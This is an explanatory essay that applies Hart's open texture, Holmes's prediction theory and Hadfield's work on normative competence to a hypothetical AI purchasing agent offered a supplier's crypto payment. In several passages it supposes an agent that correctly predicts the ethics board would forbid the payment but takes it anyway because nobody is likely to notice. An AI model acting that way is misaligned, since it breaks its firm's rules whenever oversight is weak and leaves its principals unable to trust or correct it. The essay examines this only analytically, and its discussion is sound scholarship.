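# How open-textured rules apply to unprecedented conduct by AI agents

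## Conduct that no authority has classified

People write rules in general words before most cases arise, so it is unclear whether a rule permits or forbids some conduct. Legal philosophers call this feature of general words open texture. H. L. A. Hart, who made the term familiar in law, distinguished a rule's settled core of plain cases from its fringe of unclear ones. AI agents (software that carries out broad instructions in many steps with little supervision) can easily create unclear cases, sometimes by doing things that no court, regulator or firm has judged before. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about what it would mean for an agent to classify such an act correctly.

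### A purchasing agent and a crypto wallet

In a hypothetical case, a retailer uses an AI agent to choose suppliers and renew their contracts. One supplier offers to pay money into a crypto wallet that the agent controls if the agent renews its contract. The firm forbids any employee who buys for it from taking a personal benefit from a supplier. The agent would spend the money on computing time for the firm's own work. Everyone at the firm accepts its ethics board's decisions about the rule as final, but the board has never considered a case in which the buyer was software. No court or regulator has considered such a case either.

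The agent's conduct partly resembles that of a human buyer who took the same money for a holiday, which would plainly break the rule, and partly that of a buyer who talked the supplier into a lower price for the firm, which plainly would not.

The first difficulty is the word "employee". The agent buys for the firm, as an employee used to do, but it has no employment contract and draws no wage, so on a narrow reading the rule doesn't cover it. The rule might instead apply to a human employee behind the agent, such as the manager who set it up, but she took nothing and didn't know about the offer. Whoever wrote the rule never considered whether it should cover software.

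"Personal benefit" is also hard to apply. The money would be held outside the firm's accounts and the agent alone would decide how to spend it, which seems close to what the rule's author was worried about. Yet the firm would get the computing time. The payment probably falls outside the rule if "personal" means "for oneself and not for the firm", but inside it if the word means "under one's own control". It is also unclear whether an AI agent can have a benefit of its own at all, which the author had no reason to consider either. The board could count the agent as an employee and still find no personal benefit.

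Other rules, including bribery law, may apply to the offer, and they have their own authorities. The example concerns only the firm's rule. The agent has to take the money, refuse it or ask someone.

### Classification and authority

Classifying an act under a rule means labelling it permitted or forbidden. In *Alignment is social*, Gillian Hadfield (2025) uses "normative" to refer only to this kind of labelling, whether it happens in a court or in an argument about who left the milk out in the office kitchen. Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, and her collaborators have produced much of the recent work on AI agents and social rules.

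The label is separate from what an agent is physically able to do and from what happens to the agent afterwards. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a newcomer in a small simulated community, such as a café or a post office, that has a hidden rule. Each step the agent takes has a label *w*, which is 1 if the rule permits the step and 0 if it does not. A forbidden step remains possible, but it draws a public sanction, ω = 1 − *w*. The sanctions match the labels exactly in the simulation, but only roughly in real communities, because, as Hadfield points out, groups enforce their rules incompletely. The purchasing agent's wallet, for example, will accept the transfer whatever the rule means, and no sanction will follow if nobody notices the transfer.

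An authority is whoever a group treats as entitled to say which acts are permitted: a court, a regulator, a council of elders, a retailer's ethics board. Hadfield and Weingast (2012), in *What is Law?*, call such a body a classification institution and explain the need for one with a model of two buyers and a seller. The buyers have no police to rely on, so they can deter a dishonest seller only by boycotting him together. Each buyer has a private view of which deliveries are wrongful, so one may boycott when the other does not. A body that classifies deliveries publicly can solve this problem if its verdicts are clear and both buyers look to it.

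On this account an authority owes its position to what the group does. Hadfield says that a source is authoritative only because all the members know that everyone else will consult it in deciding whom to punish. Procedure can matter to that. In AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an interview from a research fellowship programme, Hadfield describes fieldwork among the Turkana of Kenya, whose elders settle disputes. The researchers asked people whether they would help to enforce a ruling, for instance that a man who stole a goat must hand over three. People felt less obliged to help if the elders had not announced the meeting in all the villages, as their own rules required. (The team was still analysing the data at the time.)

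A newcomer may also have to work out which body has authority. *Normative Modules* (2024) gives a simulated agent a component that predicts whether the community will criticise an act and whether a given institution will. In one experiment, the only institution in the environment had no real authority. As more of the surrounding agents ignored it, the newcomer learned to ignore it too. The purchasing agent does not have this problem, because everyone at the retailer defers to the board. An agent would have it at a firm where the legal department and the head of purchasing issued conflicting guidance.

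### Ground truth

A classifier is a program that assigns labels. Its builders score it against the ground truth, the label counted as correct for each item. When the task is to tell cats from dogs, the correct label depends on which animal is in the photograph, not on anyone's ruling. To score a classifier that identifies rule violations, though, its builders first have to decide whose label counts and what question the labeller should answer.

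Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that the second choice changes the labels a good deal. They invented four codes, for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and online comments. Each code forbade three features. For each code they collected 2,000 images or short texts. Twenty people looked at each item without seeing the rule and said only whether the features were present. The researchers recorded a violation if a person ticked any of the three. Another twenty people saw the rule and said whether the item broke it.

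People who saw the rule found fewer violations than people who labelled only the facts. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. For meals, the two groups gave significantly different verdicts on 37.8% of the items, and on 63% of the items that the fact-labellers disagreed about among themselves. Telling the fact-labellers what setting the researchers had in mind did not remove the difference. In all four settings, models trained on the factual labels judged rules to be broken more often than people did.

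The participants were online workers who applied made-up codes and had no authority, so the result doesn't establish which set of labels is right. It is still a reason not to build the purchasing agent by asking people "did the buyer receive something of value from a supplier?" and programming the agent to treat every yes as a violation. The agent would probably be stricter than the same people would be if they judged the rule directly.

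Unclassified conduct poses a deeper problem because it has no label at all. Li and colleagues can score every step a newcomer takes, including steps nobody in the community has ever taken, because they wrote the hidden rule as a function that returns 0 or 1 for any step. The retailer's rule is an English sentence and provides no such function. A program trained on the board's past decisions about human buyers would return some verdict on the wallet payment, perhaps a confident one, but its builders could not check it until the board ruled. Hadfield says in AI2050's interview that human values "are not ground truth, they are the equilibrium", a pattern that members of a group maintain by acting on it and responding to one another. Others think a correct answer can exist before anybody has given it.

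### Why agents meet such cases often

People also meet unclassified cases, but rarely enough that a colleague or a board can deal with them one at a time. Suppose, for illustration, that one contract renewal in a thousand raises a question that no earlier ruling covers. A human buyer who handles forty renewals a year would meet such a question about once in 25 years, while an agent that handles 100,000 would meet about a hundred a year. Many copies of the same agent may also face similar offers and respond to them all in the same way before any authority hears of the first.

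The range of activity matters as much as the count. Hadfield discusses a test proposed by the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman, in which an agent has a few months to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform. Such an agent would constantly sign supply contracts and deal with other businesses, and laws and customs would apply at each step. She adds that human institutions may not be accessible to agents working at such speed and volume. For example, a purchasing agent that must respond within seconds would get little help from an ethics board that meets monthly.

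Agents also do things that rule-makers did not foresee. A rule about employees' personal benefits presupposes a buyer with a private life to spend the money on. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) begins with the observation that autonomous agents have started to look for other agents' solutions to problems on public discussion boards, which have their own informal rules. Courts have only begun to hear disputes over automated conduct.

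Some unforeseen cases are easy. Hadfield retells a standard example from AI safety, in which engineers train a robot to carry boxes across a room and a vase later appears in its path. Nothing in the training concerned vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker on the same terms, a dollar a box, walks around it. She can imagine how her employer, a court or her neighbours would judge a broken vase, and they would all judge it the same way. The purchasing agent would get no such clear answer if it tried to imagine the ethics board's reaction.

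### Normative competence

Hadfield calls the worker's ability normative competence, which she defines as the ability to read what a community permits and punishes, and to adjust to it. She distinguishes this from knowing a list of norms. She argues that a person in an unfamiliar community could work out its rules by watching, including rules that were new to that person.

Current AI agents are only partly able to learn a group's unstated rules from what it enforces. Li and colleagues gave newcomers 200 steps to learn one of 50 arbitrary rules, then tested them in fresh situations. The best model finished its task without breaking the rule in 55.3% of the tests. Models sometimes corrected themselves after being sanctioned but learned little from seeing others sanctioned. Wynn and colleagues admitted a newcomer to a group debate only if its messages followed an unstated rule, such as writing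 "brimble" for "because". Agents that got better at following the rule also copied more of individual members' quirks, which nobody enforced. When the researchers capped answers at 200 words and added long quirks, such as opening with a sonnet, the agents kept the quirks, and the strongest model followed the rule less than half as often. A purchasing agent with this weakness might notice that its human colleagues refuse suppliers' gifts and write short emails, but not know which of the two the board cares about.

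Both experiments concern rules whose content is already definite, and they leave open what competence would mean in cases that content doesn't settle. Use of the term "competence" is also not entirely consistent. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) uses it for something that goes "beyond superficial compliance", and gives the example of an AI moderator that may follow the wording of a ban on slurs perfectly, but enforces it so rigidly that it bans minority users who have reclaimed the words.

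Competence with a rule could mean classifying acts accurately, or it could mean accepting the rule, that is, treating it as a standard for one's own conduct and for criticising others. An agent can do one without the other. In Li and colleagues' simulation, the newcomer's reward is its task reward minus a penalty λ for each sanction. An agent that maximised this total could label every step correctly and still take a forbidden one whenever the gain exceeded λ. To distinguish such failures from failures to learn the rule, the researchers also told one model the rule and checked whether it complied. Similarly, a purchasing agent might correctly predict that the board would forbid the wallet payment, but take the money because the board is unlikely to find out. Another might accept the rule as binding but misclassify the payment, refusing it although the board would have allowed it.

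Four answers to the purchasing agent's problem recur in the literature. The agent could predict how the ethics board would classify the conduct and adopt that classification. It could extend the rule to the new case by reasoning from the rule's purpose, or from the principles behind it and the board's past decisions. It could accept the rule as its own standard and ask what the rule requires of a buyer in its position, as well as what the board would punish. Or it could conclude that the rule doesn't settle the case, and either apply a default, such as refusing any unapproved payment, or refer the question to the board before acting.

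## Hart on the settled core and open fringe of rules

These four answers compete only where the retailer's rule leaves the case open, so it matters why rules have gaps and what someone is doing when they fill one. A lot of later work in legal philosophy starts from Hart's account of these two questions. He took the term "open texture" from the philosophy of language, where it applied to far stranger cases than his.

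### Waismann's cat

Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher in the Vienna Circle, introduced open texture in his 1945 paper *Verifiability*. *Closing In on Open Texture* (Thornton, 2023) explains that he was arguing against the theory that the meaning of a statement is the method of verifying it. Suppose a woman says that there is a cat next door, then opens the door, sees one, strokes it and gets it to purr. If the animal later grew to a gigantic size or came back to life after dying, she could call it a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties. Neither the ordinary use of "cat" nor any further fact about the animal settles which is right. Waismann concluded that no set of observations conclusively verifies her statement, because people have never fixed how the word applies in conditions they haven't considered.

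*Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a word as open-textured if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether the word applies. The object need not exist, so a word can have open texture even if nobody has ever hesitated over applying it. Waismann's example was gold, which chemists could identify by its spectrum. A substance might pass every test for gold and also emit a new sort of radiation. Established use would not determine whether that substance is gold, because people define gold only well enough to tell it from other metals.

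Waismann called open texture "something like possibility of vagueness". People already use a vague word, such as "heap" or "pink", in a fluctuating way, and they can remove the vagueness with a more exact rule. Shapiro and Roberts suggest, for example, agreeing to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. A more exact rule cannot remove open texture, because nobody knows in advance where the doubt will come from. If a cat grew to a gigantic size, people could amend the definition of "cat" to settle whether it still counted as one, but the next surprise might be of another kind.

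Many philosophers reject this because they think words such as "gold" pick out natural kinds, so that science will eventually settle every doubtful case. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on that, but they observe that people classify things for many purposes. Cooks, for example, group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges. The objection is also weak for words like "employee" and "benefit", since no natural science studies what an employee really is. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* argues instead that Waismann does not properly separate what a word's meaning leaves undecided from what speakers merely don't know. The difference would matter to the purchasing agent, because further investigation might find an answer that is unknown but not one that doesn't exist.

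Open texture often shows up when something people took for granted stops being true. Shapiro and Roberts quote a dictionary entry by the philosopher Simon Blackburn on the word "mother". People could once assume that the woman who produced the ovum also carried the child. Medical technology separated the two roles, and the word's established use did not determine which woman was the "real" mother. The words "personal benefit" rest on a similar assumption, that the buyer who controls a supplier's money is also the one who gains from it.

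### Other ways for a rule to be unclear

The retailer's rule can be unclear even without unforeseen cases. It can be vague about whether small things, such as a cup of coffee at a supplier's office, count as benefits. The firm can deal with that by setting a limit of, say, £20. A rule can also be ambiguous if one of its words has two or more established meanings. If the firm required buyers to declare any "interest" in a supplier, a very literal reader might wonder whether that included curiosity. She could tell from the context that the firm meant shares and the like, and if she couldn't, the firm could change the word. The problem with "personal" is closer to open texture. Its two readings, "for oneself" and "under one's own control", look like an ambiguity, but nobody needed to tell them apart until software began to buy things.

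Lawyers call a rule defeasible if it can give way to exceptions that nobody has listed. Suppose a human buyer collapses at a supplier's warehouse and the supplier drives him to hospital. He is an employee and the ride is a personal benefit, so the rule's words cover the case, but the ethics board would be unlikely to find a breach. Hart's own example is a promise to visit a friend, which a person may break to look after someone who is dangerously ill. He denies that such exceptions turn the rule into a mere habit, writing, "A rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule."

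### No vehicles in the park

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, considers a rule that forbids bringing a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argues that people could not use general words to regulate anything unless each word had some standard instances that nobody doubted. These instances are the settled core. The open fringe, which he calls the "penumbra", consists of things that share some features with the standard instances but lack others, and nature and human invention keep adding to it.

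A judge can't deduce the answer to a fringe case from the rule. To conclude that a toy car is banned from the park, she would need two premises, that vehicles are banned and that the toy car is a vehicle, and the second is in dispute. Examining the toy more closely won't settle the dispute, since everyone may already know its size, weight and speed. Hart writes that the toy car "cannot speak up" and declare itself a vehicle for the purpose of the rule. Somebody has to decide whether it is one and take responsibility for the practical results.

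Some judges try to avoid deciding. Hart imagines one who picks out three features of an ordinary car (it normally runs on land, it can carry a person, it propels itself) and treats them as the whole test of a vehicle wherever the word occurs. This judge must ban an electric toy car and admit bicycles and aeroplanes. He may call that logic, but he can use logic only to work out what follows from a definition he has already chosen, and he chose this one without considering its effect on the park. The tick-box labels in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment, which were stricter than people's direct judgements, worked in much the same way.

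Hart thinks that judges decide sensibly at the fringe by considering social aims. He rejects the view that these aims are part of the rule and that a judge who consults them is therefore finding out what the law already required. He concedes that he cannot refute this view, because it is really a proposal to use "rule" in a wider sense, but he finds it less mysterious to say that laws are incomplete and that judges complete them with the aims in view. He also worries that, if aims counted as law in the same way as the settled core, every legal question would look like a fringe question and no clear rule could control a court.

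A decision guided by aims need not be a moral one. Hart points out that a Nazi court could choose a sentence intelligently by asking what would keep the public most afraid. Likewise, a purchasing agent that read the gifts rule in light of the firm's aims would serve those aims whether they were good or bad.

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller attacked Hart's idea of a settled core with the example of a military truck that patriots want to mount in the park as a war memorial, as Frederick Schauer recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008). Ronald Dworkin later denied that judges have the discretion Hart gives them at the fringe.

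### Ignorance of fact and indeterminacy of aim

Hart explains in "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", chapter VII of *The Concept of Law* (1961), why better drafting doesn't rid rules of their open texture. He begins with a father who wants his son to take off his hat in church. If the father takes off his own hat and tells the boy to watch, the boy has to guess which parts of the performance matter, such as which hand to use, how slowly to move, or whether to put the hat under the seat. If the father says instead that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering a church, the guesswork seems to disappear.

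Hart thinks doubt about whether a rule applies disappears only in familiar cases. In a doubtful case, the rule's words do little more than give the plain case as an example, and whoever applies the rule has to ask whether the new case resembles it "sufficiently" in "relevant" respects. Rules of interpretation can reduce the doubt but not end it, because they also contain general words. Plain cases are plain only because they keep recurring and people agree about them. So conduct may be doubtful the first time it occurs, even if everyone would find it easy to classify after ten years of similar cases.

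Hart argues that rule-makers work under two handicaps. One is ignorance of fact. A legislature cannot mark every possible situation as permitted or forbidden, because it could do so only if the world had a finite number of features and people knew all of them and every way they could combine.

The other handicap, indeterminacy of aim, follows from this ignorance. The people who banned vehicles from the park had cars, buses and motorcycles in mind. They decided that peace and quiet was worth excluding them, and to that extent their aim is definite. Then a child arrives with an electric toy car. The rule-makers had not thought of this case, so they never decided how much quiet to give up for children who enjoy such toys, and their intentions can't settle whether the ban should apply.

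This is why Hart calls the decision a choice. The general aim of peace in the park doesn't specify how much quiet to give up for children's pleasure, so the person who decides has to weigh the two and choose. Her choice makes the aim more determinate and incidentally settles whether "vehicle" includes a toy car for the purposes of this rule. The choice need not be arbitrary, and Hart expects her to defend it by pointing to resemblances that are relevant and close enough. But the reasons may not all favour one side, and another person could choose the other way without misreading the rule.

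### Settling questions before they arise

Hart would not want a rule that settled everything in advance, even as an ideal. A legislature can leave fewer choices for later by freezing the meaning of its words, as the judge with the three features does. This makes the rule more predictable, but Hart describes it as settling issues "in advance, but also in the dark", because the legislature decides cases before it knows what is at stake in them. The rule will therefore cover some cases that the legislature would have preferred to leave out.

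The retailer could have tried to close every gap years ago by forbidding its buyers, human or not, to accept anything of value from a supplier, for themselves or for the firm. That rule would clearly cover the wallet payment, but it would also cover discounts, free delivery and samples for testing, all of which the firm wants its buyers to get.

Hart says every legal system compromises between rules that people can safely apply to themselves and questions that officials settle later with the facts in front of them. The right compromise depends on the kind of conduct. A specific rule against killing works because very little outweighs a life, and the few exceptions, such as self-defence, are easy to state. A rule about which side of the road to drive on works because everyone needs to know which side to use, and it hardly matters which one the law picks.

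Some fields vary too much for specific rules, so a legislature may require industries to meet a general standard, such as a "fair rate" or "safe systems" of work, and leave an administrative body to work out what it means for each industry. The body may first hold a hearing at which firms can argue their case, and the legislature may delay penalties until the body has issued its rules. The extremes are clear from the start. A rate is not fair if it is so high that it exploits the public's need for a vital service, or so low that nobody would have a reason to run the business. Between these extremes, Hart thinks the body can only find a reasonable compromise among conflicting interests, because no single rate is uniquely correct.

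Where common experience gives people some idea of what is reasonable, the law can use a variable standard and let individuals make the first judgement. The law of negligence, for example, requires people to take due care not to injure others. Hart says this means averting substantial harm without sacrificing too much else. Drivers lose almost nothing by stopping, looking and listening where they expect traffic, unless a passenger is bleeding to death on the way to hospital. No legislature could list all such combinations of circumstances in advance. The drawback is that people may learn only afterwards, from a court, that they fell short.

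Precedent guides people by example, like the father who takes off his hat in church to show his son how to behave. Lawyers usually agree on what rule an earlier case supports. A later court can still narrow that rule by finding a relevant difference between the cases, or widen it by dropping a restriction that no statute or earlier precedent requires. Hart regards both moves as a kind of legislation, but he adds that the English courts have built up a vast number of rules through precedent that are as determinate as any statute.

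### Language or unsettled aims

In an endnote, Hart credits Waismann with the idea of open texture, but the two had different kinds of unforeseen cases in mind. Waismann's examples, which include a disappearing friend as well as the gigantic cat, are extravagant, as Zeifert says in *Rethinking Hart*. Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, notes that Waismann was concerned with experiences that people cannot yet imagine, whereas Hart's legislature, thinking about cars, could easily have thought of roller skates. Bix connects the two ideas by imagining a very careful drafter who spends hours listing everything in a park that might count as a vehicle. Any case that still surprised her would begin to resemble Waismann's.

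Bix also argues that Hart's case for discretion rests on policy rather than on a theory of language. Hart says discretion could be removed by attaching necessary and sufficient conditions to each word, but he rejects this method because of its bad results. He would not need to mention the results if language ruled the method out. Bix reports a further objection from the philosopher Gordon Baker, who thinks the argument from language is circular because Waismann's notion of open texture already assumes that nobody can write a rule whose application is never in doubt. Hart therefore can't use the notion to show that legal rules leave doubts.

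Loose words do little harm in conversation. Bix observes that if a friend calls a skateboard "that vehicle", her listener finds the usage quaint but understands her. Neither of them has to decide whether a skateboard really is a vehicle, but a park keeper enforcing a ban on vehicles does, because he must either let the skateboarder in or turn him away.

Hart's text mostly supports Bix. Hart asks why, apart from the open texture of language, nobody should want a rule that settled every case in advance, and he answers with the two handicaps. Perfectly precise words would not help rule-makers who had yet to work out what they wanted. Language still sets some limit, since Hart calls natural languages "irreducibly open-textured", and even the judge with the three features may meet a machine that is only arguably "self-propelled".

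Scholars still disagree about what Hart meant by "open texture". Thornton finds that about as many attribute it to the language of the law as to law itself, and that some switch between the two without noticing. Thornton partly blames the English translation of Waismann's phrase *Porosität der Begriffe* ("the porosity of concepts"), which leaves out the word "concepts" and so makes it easy to apply the term to anything that seems open.

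In *On the Open Texture of Law*, Schauer (2011) attributes to Hart the stronger claim that law has an open texture beyond that of its words, and that legal rules are therefore necessarily defeasible (always open to exceptions they don't list). Schauer replies that this is true only of certain rules in certain legal systems. He seems right about the retailer, which could tell its ethics board to apply the gifts rule exactly as written, even to the man whom the supplier drove to hospital. That would be harsh, but the firm would still have a rule. The instruction wouldn't help the board decide about the wallet payment, though, because banning unlisted exceptions doesn't make "personal benefit" any clearer.

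Another of Bix's criticisms, which bears on who gets to choose, is that Hart writes as though the same people make a rule and apply it. In Hart's account, "we" frame the rule, "our" aim turns out to be unsettled, and "we" then settle it. But courts mostly apply rules that somebody else made. Anyone who thinks judges should only carry out the legislature's will would tell them to search its records, or to ask what it would have said about skateboards if it had thought of them. Hart recommends neither. He infers the rule-makers' aim from the cases their words clearly cover and treats it as unsettled beyond those.

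### The wallet payment as a fringe case

On Hart's account, the wallet payment falls in the open fringe of the retailer's rule because it resembles both the holiday money and the negotiated discount. Which resemblance counts for more depends on the rule's purpose. The firm may have wanted to stop buyers from enriching themselves, to make them choose suppliers on merit, or to keep its money where it could audit it. A ban on personal benefits served all three aims while the buyers were human. When the buyer is an AI agent, a payment can conflict with some of these aims but not others. The agent would not enrich itself in any obvious sense, but it would hold money that nobody audits, and it might renew with a worse supplier because that supplier paid.

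The rule's aim is probably settled in part, since nobody at the firm would want a bad contract renewed for the sake of a side payment, whoever got the money. But the supplier may be the best one available, and then the firm has to weigh free computing time against control over its own money, which it has never done. Hart would say that the board makes the rule's aim more determinate when it decides, and that the board could reasonably decide either way.

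The retailer fits Hart's "we" better than most courts do, if the board speaks for the people who wrote the rule. The agent is not obviously one of them. If the firm had adopted a variable standard, such as "buy as a loyal buyer would", the agent would have had to weigh the interests itself and accept correction later, as drivers do under the law of negligence. This is riskier for an agent with many copies than for one human buyer. The firm could instead have the board write specific rules for software buyers and impose no penalties until then. Or the board could rule on this one payment and leave later agents to work out whether the ruling covers every wallet or only those the firm cannot inspect.

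The firm has done none of these things. It has a specific prohibition with an open fringe, and Hart would leave the fringe to "an informed, official choice". He says much less about what the person who faces the question should do before officials choose. He rejects the theory that legal rules are only predictions of what courts will do, but admits that, at the fringe, "a guarded prediction" of the court's decision is very often all anyone can usefully offer.

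## Classifying by predicting the authority

Hart treats prediction as a fallback for people who meet a fringe case before officials have decided it. Under the prediction criterion, which goes further, classifying an act correctly consists entirely in correctly forecasting what the authority would say. On this view, the purchasing agent can set aside what "personal benefit" means and ask only what the ethics board would decide about the wallet payment.

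### Holmes and the bad man

In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes said that the object of legal study is prediction. People pay lawyers, he said, because courts can call on the power of the state, and people want to know when they risk running into it. Lawyers use statutes, textbooks and old law reports to predict when that will happen. Holmes defined the law itself as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact, and nothing more pretentious".

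Holmes recommended looking at the law as a bad man would. The bad man doesn't care about his neighbours' moral rules, or about theories that derive the law from reason or ethics, but he wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. To him, a legal duty is a prediction that a court will make him suffer if he does or fails to do something. A duty to keep a contract means he will have to pay damages if he breaks it, and a fine is no different from a tax of the same amount. Holmes denied that this was cynical. He thought the law recorded a society's moral life, but that lawyers would misunderstand it if they read words like "malice" in their moral sense.

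A forecaster has to decide which facts will affect the decision. Holmes's lawyer doesn't mention that his client wore a white hat when he made a contract, because he foresees that the court will act the same way regardless of the hat. Relevance is harder to predict in an unprecedented case. The ethics board might consider it irrelevant, like the white hat, that the buyer is software, or it might decide differently because of it. Its past decisions all involved human buyers, so they don't show which it will do.

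Holmes did not think logic could fill such gaps. "You can give any conclusion a logical form," he said, but the conclusion rests on a judgement, often an unconscious one, about which of several competing social aims matters more. So anyone who wants to predict the outcome of a new kind of case has to know how judges weigh those aims. Holmes thought future lawyers would need statistics and economics to study law. He also expected any authority's decisions to have some order. Even if a despotic and whimsical emperor had to approve every ruling, he thought, people would look for a pattern to predict the next one.

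### Punishing the same acts

Holmes's bad man fears the power of the state. Hadfield and Weingast leave the state out of their model of two buyers and a seller, so the seller has only a boycott to fear, and it deters him only if both buyers join. In an invented example, each buyer pays the seller £100 in advance, and proper delivery costs him £60 per buyer. If he cheats one buyer, he saves £60. If she alone then refuses to buy from him in the next round, he loses £40 of profit and still comes out ahead. If both buyers refuse, he loses £80 and would have done better to deliver properly.

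The buyers therefore have to classify the delivery the same way, and the seller has to foresee their classification, or the threat can't influence him. In the model, people can't see the institution's full way of classifying deliveries, only public evidence of it, such as past decisions or incomplete rules with a method for extending them. This evidence leads everyone to the same best forecast of how the institution would classify a delivery it has never considered, although its later ruling may differ. The institution rules only if a buyer complains. Many deliveries never get an official label, and people have only the shared forecast for those.

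The best argument for the prediction view is probably that it helps a group coordinate. An agent that classified acts by its own reading of the rules might reason very well, but others couldn't anticipate the result, and if it punished people on that basis, it would often punish alone. *Normative Modules* puts this in game-theoretic terms. An institution coordinates a group if no member can gain by punishing according to some other classification while everyone else follows the institution's. Members can coordinate on a forecast of the institution's verdict even before it has ruled.

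The argument is weaker in the open fringe. Hadfield and Weingast prove their result only for the case where everyone reaches the same classification. They conjecture that the system can survive only limited ambiguity, because ambiguity makes behaviour hard to interpret. A buyer who fails to join a boycott may have given up on the institution, or she may just have thought the institution would allow the delivery. The wallet payment is ambiguous in this way, because two well-informed people at the retailer could study the same past decisions and predict opposite rulings.

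### A formal definition of competence

Hadfield and her collaborators have since built a formal model of what an AI agent needs to learn in a community like this. A classification scheme, C: S × A → {0, 1}, labels each possible action in the set A as permissible or impermissible in each possible situation in the set S. The model adds a sanctioning scheme, σ, which describes how each member responds to violations, and a joint pattern of behaviour, π*, in which no member can gain by changing only their own behaviour. Together these make up the normative environment, θ = (C, σ, π*).

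A newcomer doesn't know θ. It starts with a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible environment, and updates the belief as it sees what people do and punish. For example, the purchasing agent might consider two schemes equally likely, one that forbids only benefits a buyer keeps for himself and one that forbids any benefit under his control. It then finds an old decision against a human buyer who put a supplier's rebate into his own account but spent it all on the firm. If such a decision is four times as likely under the second scheme as under the first, the agent should give the second scheme a probability of 80%. The newcomer chooses its actions based on its belief and what it could still learn.

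Hadfield and her collaborators define competence by comparison with an agent that knows the environment from the start. An agent is ε-competent over a range of environments if the value it achieves, counting both material payoffs and sanctions, is on average within ε of what the knowing agent would achieve. If the knowing agent would earn £100 and the newcomer earns £97, the newcomer is competent for an ε of £3 but not for an ε of £2. Sometimes no newcomer can be competent for a very small ε, because if the only way to learn a rule is to break it, even a perfect learner will be punished. They hypothesise that human communities have enough in common, including institutions that a newcomer can interpret, to make a high level of competence possible.

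The definition measures payoffs and not the share of acts that an agent labels correctly, so a mistake about an act that nobody punishes may cost the agent nothing. (A separate measure, sanction regret, counts excess forbidden acts whether or not anyone punishes them.)

C is a function on all of S × A, so it labels every act in every situation, including acts nobody has performed. In the model, the purchasing agent is therefore in doubt because it doesn't know which scheme is in force, and the board's ruling would reveal a label that already existed. Some philosophers would dispute that the label existed before the ruling. Hadfield and her collaborators are more cautious outside the formalism. They write that rules have gaps, ambiguities and conflicts, so nobody can always tell in advance "how the classification institution will classify behaviors ex post". This limits how well any forecaster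 can predict the classifications, however much it has learned about the community.

### What the authority would say if asked

Most acts never come before an authority, so a forecast of actual rulings is often a poor guide to what the rules permit. Suppose the purchasing agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the board will hear about the wallet payment, and an 80% chance that the board would forbid it if it did. The probability of a ruling against the payment is then 0.8%. That low risk might satisfy Holmes's bad man, but it doesn't show that the firm allows the payment.

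Defenders of the prediction view can reply that the agent should forecast what the board would say if someone put the case to it. The relevant figure is then 80%, and the agent should classify the payment as forbidden. This version covers acts that nobody will report and new kinds of act on which there is no past ruling. It also fits Hadfield and Weingast's model, in which the seller forecasts the institution's view of a delivery before he knows whether a buyer will complain. Hadfield and her collaborators take Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined fair-minded observer, as a model for AI agents, and this spectator also judges acts that no real person sees.

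The counterfactual must specify how the question reaches the board. The board might decide differently depending on which members attend, or on whether the finance director or the supplier presents the case. It might be stricter a week after another firm's software took a bribe. The natural choice is the board as it now stands, following its usual procedure and knowing the relevant facts. Even so, its members might be so evenly divided that the order in which they spoke would decide the vote. There may then be no single answer the board would give, and the agent can offer only a probability.

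### The scorer and the players

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart argues that predictions cannot replace rules altogether, because without rules no decision would be authoritative. Staff who understood decisions and predictions of decisions, but had no notion of a rule, could forecast what both their firm's ethics board and its canteen manager would say about a gift. But nothing would make the board's decision official and the manager's a mere opinion. Hart doesn't think a habit of obeying the board would make its decisions authoritative either. A court keeps its authority when its judges change, and a new judge has that authority on her first day, before anyone has formed a habit of obeying her.

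Hadfield and Weingast's approach suggests the reply that employees may expect one another to follow whoever sits on the board, including a member who joined this morning. Hart could answer that they still need a rule to identify its members. A defender of prediction can grant this and claim only that rules about conduct, such as the gifts rule, are forecasts of decisions. Hart thinks even this narrower claim is obviously false in at least one sense, because people also use such rules as standards, for instance when they criticise others or accept criticism. An employee who tells a colleague that he shouldn't have taken a gift is not just forecasting what the board will do. The purchasing agent could still take the board's authority as given and forecast its decisions about gifts.

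Hart's example of a scorer raises a further problem for the prediction criterion. Players without an official scorer keep score by applying the scoring rule themselves, and they mostly agree. Then they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. A player who says "that was a run" is still applying the scoring rule as well as she can. If the scorer disagrees, her statement has no effect on the result, but Hart thinks it would be absurd to call it a failed prediction of his ruling. The scorer must apply the same rule, and he can't do that by predicting his own ruling. When people say that the score is what the scorer says it is, they mean that nobody can overturn his ruling, not that he is always right.

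Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", which has no scoring rule except that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. In that game the players' statements about the score could only be predictions, and the scorer could never make a mistake. Cricket's scoring rule has a settled core that the scorer is not free to ignore. A drunk scorer might record a run when the batsman never moved. Cricket can continue despite a few such rulings, but if they become frequent and the players accept them, the game is no longer cricket.

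The prediction criterion therefore gives odd results when an authority is plainly wrong. Holmes tells of a Vermont justice of the peace who heard a farmer's claim that another farmer had broken his churn. The justice looked through the statutes, found nothing about churns and gave judgment for the defendant. A neighbour who knew how literally he read the law could have predicted this, and by the prediction criterion she would have classified the case correctly. But Holmes tells the story as an example of a mistake, because the justice failed to see that a broader rule applied. Holmes could reply that a higher court would have ruled the other way, so the neighbour predicted the wrong authority. That reply doesn't work when the highest court makes a mistake, because there is no higher court whose ruling she could predict instead.

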